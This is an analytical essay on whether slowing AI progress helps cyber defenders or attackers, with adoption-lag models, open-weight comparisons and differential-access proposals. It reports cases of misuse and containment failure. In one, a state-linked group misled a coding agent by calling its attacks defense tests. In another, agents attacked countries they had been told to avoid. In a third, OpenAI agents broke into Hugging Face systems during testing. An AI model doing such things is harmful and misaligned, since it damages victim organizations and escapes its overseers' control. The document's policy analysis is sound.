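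A defense must first match the threat. The Ebola vaccine did not help against Sudan virus, whereas a smallpox vaccine happened to work against mpox. Production must also be complete or quick to complete, since the vaccine stored in a tank in Denmark could not be used until it was put into vials. A lack of legal permission can then hold back finished doses, as it did at the uninspected plant, while permission to give smaller injections can make the supply go further. Even after that, vaccinators in Congo needed safety and trust, and website owners needed to know where PHP was running. All this has to happen before the damage is done, which for Ebola meant before early 2015.

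A defense that fails any one of these five conditions may help little in the crisis. If each condition had an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, a defense in stock would help only about a third of the time (0.8^5 = 0.33). An estimate of the expected harm from delay that counts only the chance of a crisis would be about three times too high. The conditions are not independent, though, since a government that bottles its vaccine in advance has probably also arranged an inspection.

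More capable AI would help most with matching defenses to threats. It might design a vaccine that covers several Ebola species, or prove that a suspected flaw is dangerous enough to repair now, as AI did for PHP. Delaying AI capabilities puts those gains at risk. During a delay, though, health departments could still order vaccine vials and website owners could still list their servers. Those preparations would have protected many people sooner in 2022 and 2026.

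## Whether a delay also holds back attackers

The hospital calculations include what defenders lose when more capable AI comes later, but not what attackers lose. Attackers also have to wait for someone to build a stronger model. If they would have used it much sooner than defenders, a delay may set them back more. In that case, slow adoption by defenders would make the delay a benefit to them rather than just a small loss.

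### Fast attackers and slow defenders

The main step in this argument comes from Lohn, who points out that defenders usually need far more permissions than attackers. In many organizations, managers have to approve buying a new tool, hiring someone to run it, and sometimes even wiping an infected computer. On a classified government network, for example, defenders must go through a long approval process before they can install AI software, while an intruder installs it without approval. Lohn concludes that where bureaucracy sets the defenders' pace, "speed of progress benefits attackers more than defenders".

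Lohn does not recommend a delay, but suggests ways for defenders to act faster. An agency could approve a whole product line in advance, so that staff get each new version immediately, or let junior staff make urgent decisions. Lohn also argues that faster tools might help defenders more, because attackers already work quickly and have less time to save. Lohn collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and finds no single answer about which side AI will favor.

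Recent evidence suggests that attackers could move very fast. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents found an undisclosed flaw when he had only a rough idea of what it was about. An attacker could have done the same well before the public patch.

### Counting unanswered advances

Suppose attackers start using a new AI capability one month after its release, while defenders need 12 months to adopt a defense against it. For 11 months, the advance is *unanswered*. If a new advance comes every six months, attackers have two unanswered advances for five months out of every six, and one for the remaining month. If *a* is the attackers' adoption time, *d* the defenders', and *T* the time between advances:

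average number of unanswered advances = (*d* − *a*) / *T*

With six months between advances, the average is 11/6, or about 1.8. With 18 months it is 11/18, or about 0.6, and defenders are fully caught up for seven months out of every 18.

| Time between advances | Average number unanswered | Share of time with none unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 | 0% |
| 12 months | 0.9 | 8% |
| 18 months | 0.6 | 39% |
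| 24 months | 0.5 | 54% |

The adoption times are invented, but an advance every six months is close to the recent pace. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network. By December, two OpenAI models had taken over a much better defended one, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had switched off the two models' safeguards against misuse.

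A slower pace does not shorten the 11 months for which each advance goes unanswered. Ten advances add up to 110 months of exposure whether they arrive over five years or fifteen. Defenders suffer less harm per year at the slower pace, but the total harm on the way to a given level of AI falls only under further conditions. Defenders might use the extra time to respond in less than 12 months, or advances might be more dangerous in combination, for example if attackers can use one to find flaws and another to exploit them unnoticed. If two unanswered advances do four times as much harm per month as one, each advance causes 21 units of harm at the faster pace, where two are unanswered for five months of every six (5 × 4 + 1). At the slower pace they never overlap, and each causes 11.

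### If better tools speed up adoption

The calculation assumes that all advances matter equally, that both sides get each model on the same day, that adoption times never change, and that defenders can work on several advances at once. If a hospital can deal with only one advance at a time, taking a year for each, it falls one further behind every year when two arrive annually, but would keep up if only one did. The hospital might also skip an old tool and adopt the newest, and then a fast pace would harm it less.

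An AI advance that defenders haven't matched may also do little damage. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) observe in *Sovereign by necessity* that AI-run attacks have so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. An organization that fixed these weaknesses could withstand many attacks without matching every advance in AI.

The assumption of constant adoption times matters most, because better AI might help defenders test and install their defenses. If advances come three times as fast, the gap between the two sides' adoption times has to shrink to a third, from 11 months to less than four, before defenders are better off. Suppose each advance shortens the defenders' 12 months by 10 percent:

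| Years from now | Unanswered, with an advance every 6 months | Unanswered, with an advance every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Defenders do better under the slower pace for about six years, and under the faster pace after that. Lohn's observation about bureaucracy is therefore a reason for a slowdown of a few years, while the observation that defenders have room to improve is a reason against a much longer one. But if the main obstacle is a director who will not approve downtime, better tools may hardly shorten adoption, and the slower pace would remain better for defenders.

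### Attackers who need not wait

A delay holds back attackers only if it applies to the models they use. Many attackers can turn to *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, run and alter, including to remove the safeguards.

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly half a year in cyberattack skills. AISI put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar gap in October.

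The newest comparison fits both estimates. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests of a Chinese model on three simulated networks. Moonshot AI published the model's weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was much weaker. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July it completed a simulated attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times.

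Epoch AI puts the gap in general AI abilities at about four months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it had widened slightly since October 2025. So the narrowing in cyberattack skills doesn't show that open-weight models are catching up in everything. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

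Some attackers have used closed models. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent against about 30 organizations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group falsely presented the attacks to the agent as tests of defenses, and the agent then did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Delaying closed models could hold back groups like this one, at least until they found a substitute.

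A case from July 2026 suggests that attackers can easily find an alternative to closed models. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, studied an attacker who had set up Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools but carried out the attacks mainly with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* reports that OpenAI's safeguards had blocked some requests and that OpenAI eventually disabled a linked account. So the safeguards on closed models can work without stopping the attacker.

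### The PaperCut campaign

In a much larger campaign at the end of August, hundreds of AI agents attacked organizations that run PaperCut, a program for managing office printers. According to GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild*, the main account of the campaign, the agents compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries. *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) reports that 204 of the 395 identified victims were in education, probably because many schools and universities use the program.

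The attacker, whom GreyNoise believes to be Russian-speaking, went from an empty workspace to the first real victim in less than four hours. Later, the attacker's agents broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds. They also attacked organizations in several countries that the attacker had told them to avoid. The agents ran on OpenAI's Codex software, but with a DeepSeek model instead of an OpenAI one. A pause at OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore not have taken away the model used in the campaign.

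PaperCut had already released emergency patches on August 27, four days before the attacker began work, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*. The victims needed to install patches faster more than they needed a better way to find or repair flaws, as the adoption reply would predict. But four days is far less than most organizations take to patch, so the campaign also supports the assumption that attackers move first.

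The campaign does not show how much more a stronger model would have achieved. The agents gained full control of the network at only 12 of the 395 organizations, or 3 percent. If a better model had raised that share to 30 percent, about 120 organizations would have lost control of their networks. That possible increase is a reason to hold back the next generation of attack tools, provided that a delay would affect them.

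### Delay by some developers and delay by all

Suppose a leading company would release a new model in month 0, with safeguards that keep attackers from using it, and an open-weight equivalent would follow in month 6. Attackers again need one month to adopt it and defenders need 12. Now the leading company postpones its model by a year:

| | Attackers start using the capability | Defenders have adopted a defense | Months exposed |
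|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | Month 7 | Month 12 | 5 |
| Only leading companies delay | Month 7 | Month 24 | 17 |
| Only leading companies delay, and defenders use the open-weight model | Month 7 | Month 18 | 11 |
| All developers delay | Month 19 | Month 24 | 5 |

If only the leading companies delay, the exposure more than triples, unless defenders are willing to use the open-weight model. If all developers delay, the exposure stays at five months, because attackers and defenders both wait an extra year.

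These defenders are slow but not overloaded, so each month of delay postpones their protection by a month, as it would for a vaccine that has to go through trials. A hospital with a full queue, whose staff are busy with earlier work until month 30 whether or not there is a delay, is exposed for 23 months if nobody delays or if only the leading companies do. If all developers delay, the exposure falls to 11 months. A delay therefore sets back defenders who are merely slow, but not those with a full queue, and it helps the latter if it also postpones the attackers' models.

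Real delays would probably fall between these cases, because open-weight developers partly depend on the leaders. Some may use *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, and Ee and Kraprayoon consider this very hard to stop. Distillation weakens restrictions on access, but a delay at the leading companies would give followers who use it less to copy. If followers could advance only by copying, they would stay six months behind, and a delay by the leaders would work like a delay by everyone.

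An international agreement might not immediately stop attackers' tools from improving, either. If it only forbade models stronger than today's best, open-weight developers could spend the first several months catching up. By the end of a one-year delay, attackers might have nearly the same models as defenders.

Woodward and Rogoyski describe how, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from Americans, so it disabled the models for everyone. Businesses and government agencies in allied countries lost access without warning, while anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model could keep using it. Unlike this order, a capability delay would leave existing models in use, but the case shows how a rule that binds one company can hurt defenders more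 than attackers.

A natural virus spreads whether or not AI companies slow down, so for ordinary pandemics a delay postpones defenses without any offsetting benefit. Someone who needs AI's help to engineer a virus may have to wait if the delay also covers the models they can get. A misaligned AI system cannot attack until someone has trained it, so delaying its development always postpones the attack. That delay helps most if researchers can use existing models to develop a defense in the meantime.

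### What defenders do with a head start

An *adaptation buffer* is the time between when a dangerous capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely available. In cybersecurity, it now lasts about as long as open-weight developers take to catch up. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that restricting access to a new model lets defenders use this time to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same capability.

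They coined the term differential access in a May 2025 report. A developer following this strategy might release a weak model to everyone, give a stronger one to vetted security staff, and reserve the most dangerous for a handful of organizations. The report also proposed letting a few important software suppliers use advanced AI to test and patch their code, as Glasswing's partners later did. Ee and Kraprayoon stress that the aim is to widen the gap between defenders and attackers, so helping defenders use a model matters as much as keeping it from attackers.

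In the calculation, a six-month head start for defenders reduces the average number of unanswered advances nearly as much as a large slowdown. With the head start, attackers adopt each capability seven months after defenders first get it, so the average falls from 1.8 to (12 − 7)/6, or 0.8, without slowing AI. Slowing the pace to one advance every 18 months instead reduces it to 0.6, and doing both reduces it to 0.3. But only defenders who get early access and begin work at once gain the full six months. A hospital that has to wait for general release is still exposed for 11 months, except where its software suppliers repair flaws for it.

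Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that buffers have drawbacks. People wait longer for a new model's other benefits, including lifesaving ones. Outsiders find it harder to check a company's claims about a model they cannot use. Companies with early access also pull further ahead of those without it.

Defenders can also waste the time a delay gives them, a point Ee and Kraprayoon make by comparison with China's zero-COVID policy. China left many older people unvaccinated and relied on vaccines that were less effective than the mRNA vaccines used in the West.

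China's zero-COVID policy suggests two separate risks in delaying AI. Defenders might have weaker tools, as China had weaker vaccines, and hospitals might fail to install even those. The policy did keep people from catching the virus while it was in force, but China made the mistake of leaving so many vulnerable people with so little protection when it ended.

To avoid this, Ee and Kraprayoon propose a government-backed program modeled on Operation Warp Speed. Officials would first choose which defenders to help, starting with services such as water and electricity and with suppliers that protect many customers at once. Engineers would then turn AI models into tools for those defenders and help install them. An existing American program is spending more than $40 million on automated patching tools for hospitals, with simulated hospitals for testing them. Governments could do much of this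 work with today's models even without a delay, but attackers would then get the next models sooner.

### Delaying development, delaying release and starting with defenders

A company can postpone training a new model, train it but postpone its general release, or give it to defenders first. Until a model is trained, nobody can steal or copy it, and it cannot break out of a test. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing, so a later release date would not have prevented the attack. Postponing training would have delayed the attack, but Woodward and Rogoyski blame OpenAI for reducing the safeguards and failing to isolate the test. If they are right, better containment could have prevented the attack without delaying the model.

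Postponing training also keeps the model from defenders who could use it immediately. Mozilla, for example, repaired flaws in Firefox about as fast as Mythos found them. Training a model but withholding it helps Mozilla no more than postponing training does, although the company can then share the model quickly in an emergency. Early access is clearly better for such defenders than either kind of delay, as long as the company can keep the model from attackers.

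If the adoption reply is right, a hospital with a full queue loses little when AI companies postpone either training or general release. But it would also gain little from early access, so someone who argues that hospitals could not use next year's model cannot also count on a six-month head start to protect them. The hospital needs staff, tested tools and permission to install patches, whichever release policy AI companies choose.

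Taken alone, the reply best supports delaying general release while giving the model early to defenders who can use it. Overloaded organizations would lose little protection, and software makers could still fix their products. But this would hold attackers back only until an open-weight model catches up, which now takes about half a year. Delaying development as well could hold attackers back for longer if other developers also slowed down, but the fastest defenders would lose their early access.
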